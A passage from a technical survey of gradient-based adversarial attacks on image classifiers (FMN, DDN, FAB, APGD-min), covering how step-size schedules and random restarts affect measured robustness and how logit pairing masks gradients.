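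HO-FMN was faster, though, at about 5 seconds against 18 to 20 for the bisection. This excludes tuning, which took 263 seconds for one combination of loss, optimiser and schedule. At these speeds, the time saved would make up for tuning one combination after about 2,500 images. For all twelve combinations tested, it would take around 30,000 images, three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

### Penalties, spheres and hyperplanes

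Other attacks reduce the distance while they search for a misclassified point. Carlini and Wagner's attack, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes it, adds a penalty to the squared distance and minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x')$$

The untargeted form of $f$ equals the margin while the predicted label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. The penalty therefore pushes a correctly classified point towards misclassification. Once the point is misclassified, only the distance term is left, and it pulls the point straight back towards the original input, so the point hovers around the boundary.

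The constant $c$ is hard to choose. Suppose the boundary lies at distance $D$ and the margin falls by $m$ per unit of distance. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the search stops at distance $cm/2$, which is short of the boundary unless $c$ is at least $2D/m$. A much larger $c$ crosses the boundary, but each step overshoots, so the perturbation ends up larger than necessary. The attack therefore runs a line search over $c$, with a complete optimisation for each value. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best constant for different MNIST images ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained models often needed a higher $c$, as the formula would suggest if their boundaries are farther away and their margins fall more slowly.

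Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no penalty. It takes a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy and then rescales the whole perturbation to a sphere of radius $\epsilon_k$ around the original image. If the current point fools the model, the radius is multiplied by $1 - \gamma$ for the next step, and otherwise by $1 + \gamma$, with $\gamma$ fixed throughout. They report norms comparable to those of Carlini and Wagner's attack after as few as 100 iterations. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours.

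FAB, by Croce and Hein, has no step size. At each iteration, it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, which turns the boundary with each rival class into a hyperplane, and picks the nearest hyperplane. It then projects both the current point and the original input onto that hyperplane and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly to cross the real boundary. The weight on the original input's projection, usually at most 10%, pulls the search towards the input. Whenever the new point is misclassified, FAB cuts the perturbation to 90% of its length and continues from there.

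This 10% retreat never shrinks, so FAB ends by using three more forward passes to search for the boundary on the straight line between the best point and the original input. The first run starts at the original input. Each random restart begins at a distance from the original input equal to half the smallest perturbation norm found so far, or half a preset threshold if no run has succeeded yet. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports that more restarts keep improving the results.

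### How FMN moves

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, which extends DDN's growing and shrinking radius to the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms and decays the rate at which the radius changes. FMN uses the margin as the loss $L$ and searches for a perturbation that makes it negative. Each iteration computes the gradient $g$ of the margin, updates the radius, and then updates the perturbation.

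The radius step depends on what the attack has found so far:

$$\epsilon_k = \begin{cases} \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + L / \|g\|_q & \text{if it has found no adversarial point yet} \\ \epsilon_{k-1}(1 + \gamma_k) & \text{if it has found one, but the current point is not one} \\ \min\big(\epsilon_{k-1}(1 - \gamma_k),\ \|\delta^\star\|_p\big) & \text{if the current point is adversarial} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta^\star$ is the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, and $\|g\|_q$ is the dual norm of the gradient. For $\ell_\infty$, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

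The first line estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the model as linear. For example, with a margin of 3 and a gradient whose absolute entries add up to 100, the boundary should be another 0.03 away, or nearly eight brightness levels. This lets the attack cover most of the distance in a few iterations instead of growing the radius by 5% at a time. If the attack finds a point well inside the current radius, the minimum in the last line immediately reduces the radius to the norm of the best point.

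The gradient step is an ordinary PGD step with a normalised gradient:

$$\delta_k = \Pi_{\epsilon_k}\Big(\delta_{k-1} - \alpha_k \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big)$$

where $\Pi_{\epsilon_k}$ projects the perturbation into the ball of radius $\epsilon_k$. A final clip keeps the pixels valid. DDN always stretches or shrinks the perturbation to lie exactly on the sphere, whereas FMN leaves it alone if it already fits inside the ball. Pintor and colleagues found the constant rescaling a problem for sparse norms, where it hinders the search for a good direction.

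Both $\gamma_k$ and $\alpha_k$ follow the cosine schedule described earlier, in a single cycle that lasts the whole run. Pintor and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations and decreased $\gamma$ from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001. The step length $\alpha$ started at 1, 5 or 10, or at 10, 100 or 1,000 under $\ell_\infty$, and fell to 0.00001. The $\ell_\infty$ step lengths are not directly comparable to a radius of 0.03, because they measure the Euclidean length of a step over the whole image. A step of length 10, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 0.18. The projection then cuts nearly all of them back to the edge, much as it does after a long sign step.

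### A boundary at distance 1.00

Two runs can show what decaying $\gamma$ does. We assume that the perturbation always points straight at the nearest part of the boundary, at distance 1.00, so the point is adversarial whenever the radius is at least 1.00. Both runs start at a radius of 1.10 and make 20 updates. One keeps $\gamma$ at 0.05, and the other decays it from 0.05 to 0.0001 on FMN's cosine schedule.

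| Update | Radius, fixed $\gamma$ | Radius, decaying $\gamma$ | Decaying $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1000 | 1.1000 | |
| 1 | 1.0450 | 1.0453 | 0.0497 |
| 2 | 0.9928 | 0.9943 | 0.0488 |
| 3 | 1.0424 | 1.0414 | 0.0473 |
| 4 | 0.9903 | 0.9943 | 0.0452 |
| 5 | 1.0398 | 1.0367 | 0.0427 |
| 9 | 1.0346 | 1.0268 | 0.0290 |
| 10 | 0.9829 | 1.0011 | 0.0251 |
| 13 | 1.0294 | 1.0106 | 0.0137 |
| 14 | 0.9780 | 1.0001 | 0.0104 |
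| 19 | 1.0217 | 0.9994 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.9706 | 0.9995 | 0.0001 |
| Closest adversarial point | 1.0217 | 1.0001 | |

After 20 updates, the closest adversarial point found with the fixed rate is still 2.2% too far from the original input, compared with about 0.01% for the decaying rate. Both runs end at a radius below 1.00, where the model still classifies correctly, but this doesn't affect the result because the attack returns the closest adversarial point it has found rather than the last point it tried.

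A fixed rate still makes progress, however, because one shrink and one growth together multiply the radius by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$. Each successful point is therefore a quarter of a percent closer than the one before. Rony and colleagues note that this drift gives DDN a finer search. In the example, the fixed-rate run reaches 1.0015 after 35 updates. The radius then overshoots, jumps back up to 1.049, drifts down again and reaches 1.0002 after 76 updates. The decay therefore mainly speeds up the approach, and with a budget of 1,000 iterations it should bring the final point only slightly closer.

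A decaying rate can also become too small before the radius has shrunk enough. In the 20-update run, shrinking the radius at every update would reduce it by only 38% in total. If the first adversarial point were twice as far away as the nearest one, the radius rule could not shrink the radius to the nearest point's distance unless the gradient step happened to find a much closer point inside the ball. Over 1,000 iterations, this limit does not matter in practice.

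The example also leaves out the harder part of the problem, which is moving along the boundary to the point closest to the input. On a real network, the attack seldom crosses the boundary at that point first, so the gradient step has to move it there. The decay of $\alpha$ should help for the same reason that shrinking steps help PGD. Neither rate can move the attack from one stretch of boundary to a closer one on the opposite side of the input.

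### Measured distances

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with DDN, FAB, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and an attack by Brendel and Bethge that starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary. They used 1,000 test images per model and gave each attack about 1,000 forward passes per run. The table shows median $\ell_2$ distances for three of their seven models. "Best of many" takes the smallest distance for each image over 10 to 16 runs with different settings or starting points. "One setting" uses the same settings for every image.

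| Attack | Madry, MNIST: best of many | Madry, MNIST: one setting | Madry, CIFAR-10: best of many | Madry, CIFAR-10: one setting | Carmon, CIFAR-10: best of many | Carmon, CIFAR-10: one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.22 | 5.15 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| FAB | 1.36 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| DDN | 1.71 | 2.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FMN | 1.23 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

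Going from one setting to the best of many on the Madry CIFAR-10 model cut the median perturbation size by 14% for FAB, 9% for FMN and 3% for DDN. This effect is larger than most of the differences between attacks in the "best of many" columns. It doesn't isolate the benefit of random restarts, because the runs mix different settings with different starts. FAB had three random starting points for each setting. FMN started once from the original image and once from an adversarial point, and DDN varied only its initial radius and number of iterations. Pintor and colleagues don't report separate medians for each start.

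The attacks' results were even closer under $\ell_\infty$. With the best of many runs on the Madry CIFAR-10 model, FAB reached a median perturbation of 0.033, and both FMN and the Brendel-Bethge attack reached 0.032. On the Madry MNIST model, FMN had the largest median of the three, at 0.339 against 0.337 and 0.330. FMN's clearest advantage under $\ell_\infty$ was that it needed less tuning. With one setting for all CIFAR-10 images, its median rose only to 0.034, compared with 0.038 for FAB and 0.044 for Brendel-Bethge.

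FMN also did well as a fixed-radius attack. With 1,000 queries each, FMN fooled an ImageNet ResNet-18 on 65.8% of images within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.15, and PGD with a tuned step size fooled it on 61.7%. Under $\ell_\infty$, FMN reached 55.2% and PGD 51.0%, although on a second network, VGG-16, both reached 49.0%. Searching for the smallest perturbation therefore didn't lower the success rate at a given radius in these tests. The comparison doesn't show why FMN did better, because FMN differs from PGD in both its moving radius and its decaying step.

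### What the schedule contributes

DDN and FMN are the most natural pair for judging the decay, because both grow and shrink the radius by the same factors and only FMN reduces the rate. With one setting for all images, DDN found the smaller median on three of the seven models, FMN did on another three, and they tied on the last. FMN won more often when the best of many runs was used, but there it also had the extra starting point. The attacks also use different losses, cross-entropy for DDN and the margin for FMN. These comparisons therefore don't isolate the decay, but a large advantage from a decaying rate over 1,000 queries would probably have produced a clearer result than three wins each.

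Pintor and colleagues also counted how many queries each attack needed to get within 10% of its final median. DDN needed fewer than FMN on five of the seven models. On the Madry CIFAR-10 model, for instance, DDN needed 13 and FMN needed 28. This isn't evidence against the decay either, because an attack whose radius swings by 5% can come within 10% without any decay, and FMN's rates had hardly moved from their initial values after 28 queries.

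*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* by Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) comes closest to testing the schedule alone. They kept FMN's radius step unchanged and varied the loss, the optimiser and the schedule for the gradient step. They tuned the initial step size and other settings separately for each combination. The table gives robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 8/255$, averaged over nine robust CIFAR-10 models. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

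| Schedule for the gradient step | Margin loss, gradient descent | Margin loss, Adam | Cross-entropy, gradient descent | Cross-entropy, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cosine with warm restarts | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Stepwise cuts | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Cut when the loss stalls | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

With the margin loss, the choice of schedule changed the mean by 0.01 under gradient descent and by up to 0.03 under Adam. Those differences are probably within the noise. Every entry for an individual model is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests that Floris and colleagues used only 50 images for each, so that a single image would move an entry by 0.02. Their results also contain two rows for gradient descent with the margin loss and the cosine schedule, and these differ from each other by 0.02 on two models. (One of them may use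 Nesterov momentum, which was part of the search.)

Warm restarts did slightly worse than the plain cosine schedule in all four columns. The differences are tiny, but they don't support the idea that resetting the step size helps FMN escape to a closer part of the boundary.

With cross-entropy, the schedule mattered far more. Under Adam, the mean was 0.83 with stepwise cuts and 0.95 or 0.96 with the other schedules. But even the best schedule was much worse than any schedule with the margin loss. In the later HO-FMN, which takes sign steps under $\ell_\infty$, cross-entropy appeared among the top three combinations on two of nine CIFAR-10 models, so the loss was probably not the only problem with the earlier runs.

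### What tuning gained in HO-FMN

Mura and colleagues widened this search in 2024. They combined three losses with plain gradient descent, Adam and an Adam variant called AdaMax. Gradient descent used either a cosine schedule or one that cuts the step for each image when its loss stalls, similar to APGD's halving rule. They ran 32 trials for every model and combination, guided by a statistical model of which settings were likely to give a small median, and then tested the three best combinations on fresh images.

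Compared with the original FMN, the top-ranked combination lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.9 to 3.9 points on the nine CIFAR-10 models, with a mean of 2.7. On three ImageNet models, at 4/255, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 2.6 points. The comparison with APGD is less clear. Mura and colleagues report beating APGD on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models, but that count uses the best of three HO-FMN combinations, chosen after seeing the test results. The top-ranked combination alone beat the better of two APGD versions on four models, tied on one and lost on four.

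The schedule can't explain the gain of 2.7 points, because the baseline already used a cosine schedule with gradient descent, and so did the top-ranked combination on six of the nine models. Nearly everything else changed. The loss was usually the difference of logits ratio instead of the margin, the steps followed the signs of the gradient, and the initial radius was infinite instead of estimated. The tuning also set the step size, momentum and weight decay for each model. Weight decay pulls every pixel of the perturbation back towards zero, so it can reduce the norm independently of the schedule.

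On three models, however, the top three include two combinations that share the loss and the optimiser and differ in the schedule. These allow a comparison of medians, although each combination still had its own tuned settings:

| Model | Architecture | Cosine | Cut when the loss stalls | Smaller median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | WideResNet-70-16 | 0.0484 | 0.0481 | Cut on stalling, by 0.7% |
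| $M_2$ | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.0480 | 0.0488 | Cosine, by 1.6% |
| $M_8$ | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.0455 | 0.0466 | Cosine, by 2.4% |

The largest of these differences is about 0.3 brightness levels, and neither schedule is always better. The table lists only the top three combinations, so it would omit pairs in which one schedule did badly. It does support the conclusion that two sensible, tuned schedules lead to nearly the same distance. Neither study includes a tuned constant step with gradient descent, so we can't tell from them how much worse it would be to have no decay.

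Medians from different set-ups also don't compare well. HO-FMN's median was 0.053 in the bisection test, but the median for the same model was 0.044 in the tuning runs. That gap is many times larger than any difference between schedules in the table.

### A shrinking radius inside APGD

Scionis and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2026. Their APGD-min keeps APGD's updates but adjusts the radius during the run, which makes it a minimum-norm attack that doesn't need bisection. The initial radius comes from the same kind of linear estimate that FMN uses. After a successful iteration, the radius shrinks towards the norm of the best perturbation so far; otherwise, it grows. The rate of change follows a cosine decay.

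The step size now shrinks in two ways. It changes in proportion to the radius, and at APGD's checkpoints the attack can also halve it and return to the best adversarial example. For example, suppose the radius starts at 10/255 and the step size at 20/255. If the radius falls to 5/255 and the attack has halved the step size twice along the way, the step size is 2.5/255. This is half the current radius, the same ratio as in ordinary APGD after two halvings. Without the proportional scaling, halving the radius would double the step size relative to the radius.

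For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, these are the only changes to APGD. For $\ell_1$, APGD-min also follows the $\ell_1$ version of APGD in updating only some of the pixels at each step, using no momentum, and basing when to cut the step size on how sparse the perturbation is.

The evidence for APGD-min is indirect. When Scionis and colleagues had an algorithm divide 12,000 queries among a pool of minimum-norm attacks under $\ell_\infty$, it gave 7,500 to the two versions of APGD-min, one with cross-entropy and one with the difference of logits ratio. APGD-min evidently finds small perturbations that the other attacks in the pool miss. But 6,000 of those 7,500 queries went to random restarts, and Scionis and colleagues don't compare the attack with a version whose radius changes at a fixed rate, or with bisection by ordinary APGD. Its success could come from APGD's updates, the moving radius,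 the decay or the restarts.

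## How much another random start can add

On a deterministic model, the starting point determines how a PGD run ends. Once a run starts to cycle, as in the one-pixel example, more iterations won't help, but a new start might. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to abandon runs that can no longer succeed, which often cut the number of iterations by a factor of ten on ImageNet models.

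### Repeated runs as repeated draws

For a given input, let $p$ be the share of starting points from which the attack succeeds. One run from a random start succeeds with probability $p$, and at least one of $R$ independent runs succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^R$$

The formula requires fresh starting points. It doesn't strictly apply to FAB, which chooses later starts using the results of earlier runs.

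Each input has its own $p$. Take an invented test set in which half the inputs have $p = 0.99$, 4% have $p = 0.3$, 2% have $p = 0.01$, and the attack can never break the other 44%. The middle columns give the inputs still classified correctly, as a percentage of the whole test set:

| Runs | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0$ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.80 | 1.98 | 44 | 49.3% |
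| 5 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.90 | 44 | 46.6% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.81 | 44 | 45.9% |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.64 | 44 | 45.6% |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 44 | 44.7% |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 44 | 44.0% |

Going from 10 runs to 20 lowers robust accuracy by only 0.3 points. This small drop doesn't mean that the curve has levelled off, because accuracy after 20 runs is still 1.6 points above its limit of 44%.

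The success rate of a single run isn't enough to predict how much restarts will add. One run breaks 50.7% of these inputs. If every input had $p = 0.507$, robust accuracy after ten runs would be 0.08%, but it is actually 45.9%. Restarts add little here because most inputs either break on the first run or never break.

If each run independently breaks an input with probability $p$, the input first falls on run $R+1$ with probability $p(1-p)^R$, which is largest when $p = 1/(R+1)$. Inputs with $p$ near 10% are therefore the most likely to first fall on the tenth run, and those with $p$ near 1% on the hundredth. If the values of $p$ were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many inputs between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, each doubling of the number of runs would lower robust accuracy by about the same amount. It therefore makes sense to judge a restart curve by its drop per doubling,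 since the drop per run shrinks even when many breakable inputs remain.

### What fifty failures prove

If $R$ runs have all failed on an input, $p$ is probably small. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $R$ failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/R}$$

This gives 26% after 10 failures, 5.8% after 50 and 0.3% after 1,000. For more than about 20 runs, $3/R$ is a good approximation.

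An input with $p = 0.01$ has a 61% chance of surviving 50 runs. In the invented test set, 45.2% of inputs survive 50 runs, and the same attack would eventually succeed on about one in 37 of these survivors, given more runs.

The bound also doesn't rule out an adversarial point, because $p$ is how often one combination of loss, step-size schedule and starting distribution finds such a point for a given input. If the gradient points away from an adversarial point almost everywhere, $p$ can be zero even though the point exists. For the four CIFAR-10 images described earlier, 20 failed PGD starts put $p$ below 14%, yet all four have adversarial points.

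### Restarts and distances

For a minimum-norm attack, a restart helps if the run ends closer to the original input. Suppose an input has two basins, meaning two sets of starting points from which runs end at different places. Runs from the first basin, which covers 10% of starts, find an adversarial point at distance 0.5. All other runs find one at distance 0.8. The expected best distance after $R$ runs is

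$$0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9^R$$

For a large test set of such inputs, the results would be:

| Runs | Inputs with the closer point found | Mean distance | Median distance | Robust accuracy at radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.77 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.68 | 0.8 | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.60 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.54 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The mean distance falls smoothly, but each input's distance changes only once, from 0.8 to 0.5. The median stays at 0.8 for six runs and drops to 0.5 on the seventh. Restarts change robust accuracy only at radii from 0.5 up to 0.8. At a radius of 0.9, the first run already breaks every input, so a test at that radius would show no benefit from restarts, even though they eventually cut the mean distance by 35%.

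On a real network, runs that end in the same basin also reach slightly different distances because they haven't fully converged. Keeping the best run removes some of this imprecision, but so would a longer run with smaller final steps. A small improvement in the mean distance therefore doesn't prove that the restarts found new basins.

### Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models

The best-known argument that restarts add little comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss levelled off. For each example, the final losses were close together with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

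They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find much better maxima than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. The evidence is strong for the examples they tested, because a much higher maximum that attracted more than 0.003% of starts would probably have shown up. But five examples give little information about how many inputs have an intermediate $p$. In the invented test set above, 6% of inputs have $p = 0.3$ or $p = 0.01$, and there is a 73% chance that five inputs chosen at random would include none of them.

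Later papers measured robust accuracy over the whole test set. Carmon and colleagues ran up to 20 restarts on their own CIFAR-10 model. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) includes a curve for a ResNet-18 whose training reuses adversarial examples from the previous pass over the data. Both papers used 40 steps of size about 0.01 per run and a radius of 8/255.

| Runs | Carmon and colleagues | Mahdi and colleagues |
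|---|---|---|
| 1 | not given | 52.23% |
| 2 | 62.7% | not given |
| 5 | 62.5% | 51.94% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 51.86% |
| 20 | 62.3% | 51.82% |

Going from 2 runs to 20 lowered the first model's robust accuracy by 0.4 points. On the second model, 19 additional runs lowered it by 0.41 points, and most of that drop came from the first four. Running a single start for 1,000 steps instead of 40 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.13 points.

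The second curve also limits how many inputs with a small $p$ can remain. Runs 11 to 20 broke four more images out of 10,000. An image with $p = 1\%$ has an 8.6% chance of first breaking in those ten runs, so four successes suggest that there were at most about 46 such images, though the estimate is rough because the count is so small. With $p = 0.1\%$, the chance is only 1%, and about 400 such images would fit the data equally well. Twenty runs therefore provide a fair amount of information about inputs with $p$ near 1%, but very little about inputs with $p$ near 0.1%.

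Other results from Mahdi and colleagues don't support their reading of the flat curves as a sign that the attack has reached its potential. On the main version of their model, which they trained for 70 epochs instead of 50, PGD with five starts left 52.97% robust accuracy and AutoAttack left 49.79%. Switching PGD to the margin loss was enough to lower its figure to 50.89%. For the model from Carmon and colleagues, the AutoAttack result given earlier is also lower than the 62.3% left by 20 starts. In both cases, plain restarts levelled off about three points above the AutoAttack result.

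Gowal and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues with tuned PGD. Robust accuracy was 45.18% under 10 runs of 20 steps and 44.51% under 180 runs of 1,000 steps. The larger attack took 900 times as many steps per image and lowered accuracy by another 0.67 points. Both steps and restarts increased, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In a separate test with 200 steps per run, however, adding restarts did not help. Combining the large PGD attack with other attacks lowered accuracy to 44.03%, so even 180 restarts had missed some adversarial points.

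### Why a nearly linear model leaves little to chance

Suppose the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the allowed region. The difference between a rival class's logit and the true class's logit then reaches its maximum at a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ box, and every run that keeps increasing that difference ends at a corner with the same value. With ten classes, there are only nine such differences, so once runs have maximized each of them, more restarts can't find anything better.

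A random start may not change which class the run climbs towards. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, it changed the class half the time. Gowal and colleagues also give a harder version in which two runs succeed only 25% of the time. That implies a success rate of $p = 13\%$ per run, so ten runs would succeed 76% of the time. Images have thousands of dimensions, though, and in a linear model with that many, the starting point matters much less.

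To see why, take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, and assume that each has a weight of size $a$ in some logit difference. An attack that moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction raises the difference by $3072\,a\epsilon$. A uniformly random start raises some values and lowers others, and most of these effects cancel. The standard deviation of the total change is

$$a\epsilon\sqrt{3072/3} = 32\,a\epsilon$$

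which is about 1% of what the attack can achieve. Unless two rival classes are almost tied on the original image, the same one will lead at nearly every random start. With the margin loss, nearly all runs will then climb towards that class. Another class may take the lead on the way, but it will usually do so in every run. For most inputs, $p$ will therefore be close to 0 or 1, which is just what produces a flat restart curve.

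This would also explain why the curve levels off too high. If the only class the model can be fooled into choosing never becomes the highest-scoring wrong class during the attack, PGD with the margin loss will fail from almost every start. Aiming a run at that class, as the MultiTargeted attack does, would solve the problem.

Gowal and colleagues tested whether real models are nearly linear in this sense. In a linear model, each logit's gradient is the same everywhere, so they sampled random points around each of ten test images and collected the gradients of every logit at those points. They used singular values to measure how many directions the gradients covered, and found that the CIFAR-10 models were closer to linear than the MNIST models.

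The linear picture is only approximate. Mądry and colleagues found that their runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box. If all the runs had climbed the same linear function, they would have ended much closer together. Runs can end far apart and still reach similar losses, perhaps because many pixels have too little effect on the loss for their final values to matter.

MNIST models have more room to bend, because the usual radius is 0.3 instead of 0.031. Mądry and colleagues varied the number of steps and restarts separately on theirs:

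| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The 19 extra runs lowered robust accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 points with 100. These drops are several times those for the CIFAR-10 models in the previous table, even though the final losses had looked concentrated. One reason may be that a narrow range of losses can include both successful and failed attacks. With ten classes, the predicted label is always correct if the cross-entropy is below 0.69 and always wrong if it is above 2.30. Between these values, whether it is correct depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

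Gowal and colleagues kept finding adversarial points on the MNIST model from the public challenge by Mądry and colleagues:

| Steps per run | Runs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 89.03% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 88.49% |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 88.21% |

Both the steps and the restarts increased between the first two rows, but only the number of runs changed between the last two, apart from any differences in tuning. The tenfold increase in runs broke 28 more images out of 10,000, and most of these probably had a $p$ between 0.05% and 0.6%. Gowal and colleagues concluded that the number of restarts mattered much more than the choice of surrogate loss on this model. The choice of loss mattered more on the CIFAR-10 models.

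### Restarts against logit pairing

Restarts have a much larger effect when a defence distorts the loss surface. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its adversarial counterpart, and reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that took less computation and needed no adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing pairs clean images with each other, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

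Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked models trained with these methods. They first searched for better step sizes and numbers of steps, and then added restarts. These are the robust accuracies on 1,000 MNIST images at a radius of 0.3:

| Training method | Default PGD: step $\epsilon/30$, 40 steps, 1 run | Step $0.65\epsilon$, 200 steps, 1 run | Step $0.65\epsilon$, 200 steps, 10,000 runs |
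|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The last two columns differ only in the number of runs. Restarts broke another 34% of the images for logit squeezing, compared with 4.7% for ordinary adversarial training. Logit squeezing protected at most 5% of the images, though it had seemed to protect 70%.

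Plots of the loss around an image showed why. For the two methods that take little compute, the surface was covered with local maxima, and most runs got stuck on one of them. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on individual images for the model trained with clean logit pairing. On some images, only a few starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong label. The 2017 histograms had no such outliers. This is a form of gradient masking in which the gradients still exist but mostly lead the attack to poor local maxima.

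On other datasets, better settings for a single run lowered robust accuracy more than restarts did. For logit squeezing on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, a longer run with larger steps reduced robust accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 runs reduced it to 1.7%. For a model that Kannan and colleagues had released, adapted to a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 31.8%, 10.0% and 3.6%.

A steep restart curve, where the attack succeeds on many inputs only after dozens of runs, means that the attack depends on lucky starts. A better loss or step size would probably find the same adversarial points sooner. The final figure is also less trustworthy, because there are probably more inputs whose $p$ is too small for the attack to succeed.

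*ME-Net*, a defence from 2019, shows how hard it can be to interpret such a curve. It deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, compared it with an ordinary adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps of $2/255$ per run:

| Runs | Adversarially trained model | ME-Net | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.4% | 48.7% | 5.3 points |
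| 20 | 42.7% | 47.2% | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 41.7% | 44.8% | 3.1 points |

Yang and colleagues stress that ME-Net remained ahead, but its lead shrank by two fifths and was still shrinking at 50 runs. Some of ME-Net's decline may come from the random mask it redraws for each prediction rather than from better starting points.

Random masks can't explain the results for the adversarially trained model, which lost 0.7 points between 10 and 20 runs, compared with 0.1 and 0.04 points for the two CIFAR-10 models discussed earlier. Its losses per doubling also showed no sign of shrinking up to 50 runs. Yang and colleagues don't explain this, so knowing that a CIFAR-10 model was adversarially trained doesn't show that ten restarts are enough.

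A flat restart curve can also hide gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks on images from paper ballots, and several iterative attacks with cross-entropy failed to reduce accuracy to 0% even with a radius of 255/255. At that radius, the attack is allowed to turn any image into any other, so it should always succeed. One momentum attack still left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy. If a model's gradients are zero or meaningless throughout the allowed region, each new random start has the same problem, and the restart curve will be flat even though adversarial examples exist.

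### Ranking models with a few restarts

Recent papers often use restarts to check that a comparison between models doesn't depend on a lucky or unlucky start. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoder networks by a statistic computed from ten-step PGD attacks. The rankings with one restart and with five had a rank correlation above 0.97, where 1 means the same order. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD with three random starts per input on several image and image-text models. The attacks succeeded more often, but models with differential attention, a variant of the usual attention mechanism, were still at least as easy to fool as their standard counterparts.

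*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) did a similar check on programs that steer several agents through a grid. It ran the attack five times and reported the lowest success rate of any run. This is a weaker test than combining the runs, where an episode counts as a failure if any run makes the program fail in it. If two runs each make the program fail in a different six of 30 episodes, the lowest success rate is 80%, but combining the runs gives 12 failures and a success rate of 60%.

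Rankings of defenses can be stable over a few restarts and still be wrong. In tests by Mahdi and colleagues, PGD with five starts gave the training method MART a higher robust accuracy than TRADES, 52.71% to 51.72%. AutoAttack reversed the order, with 47.22% for MART and 48.84% for TRADES. Adding restarts without changing the attack can also reverse a ranking. In the MNIST table above, adding logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.1 points after one run, but after 10,000 runs robust accuracy was 2.3 points lower with logit pairing than without it.

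## Starting points and targets that make the runs differ

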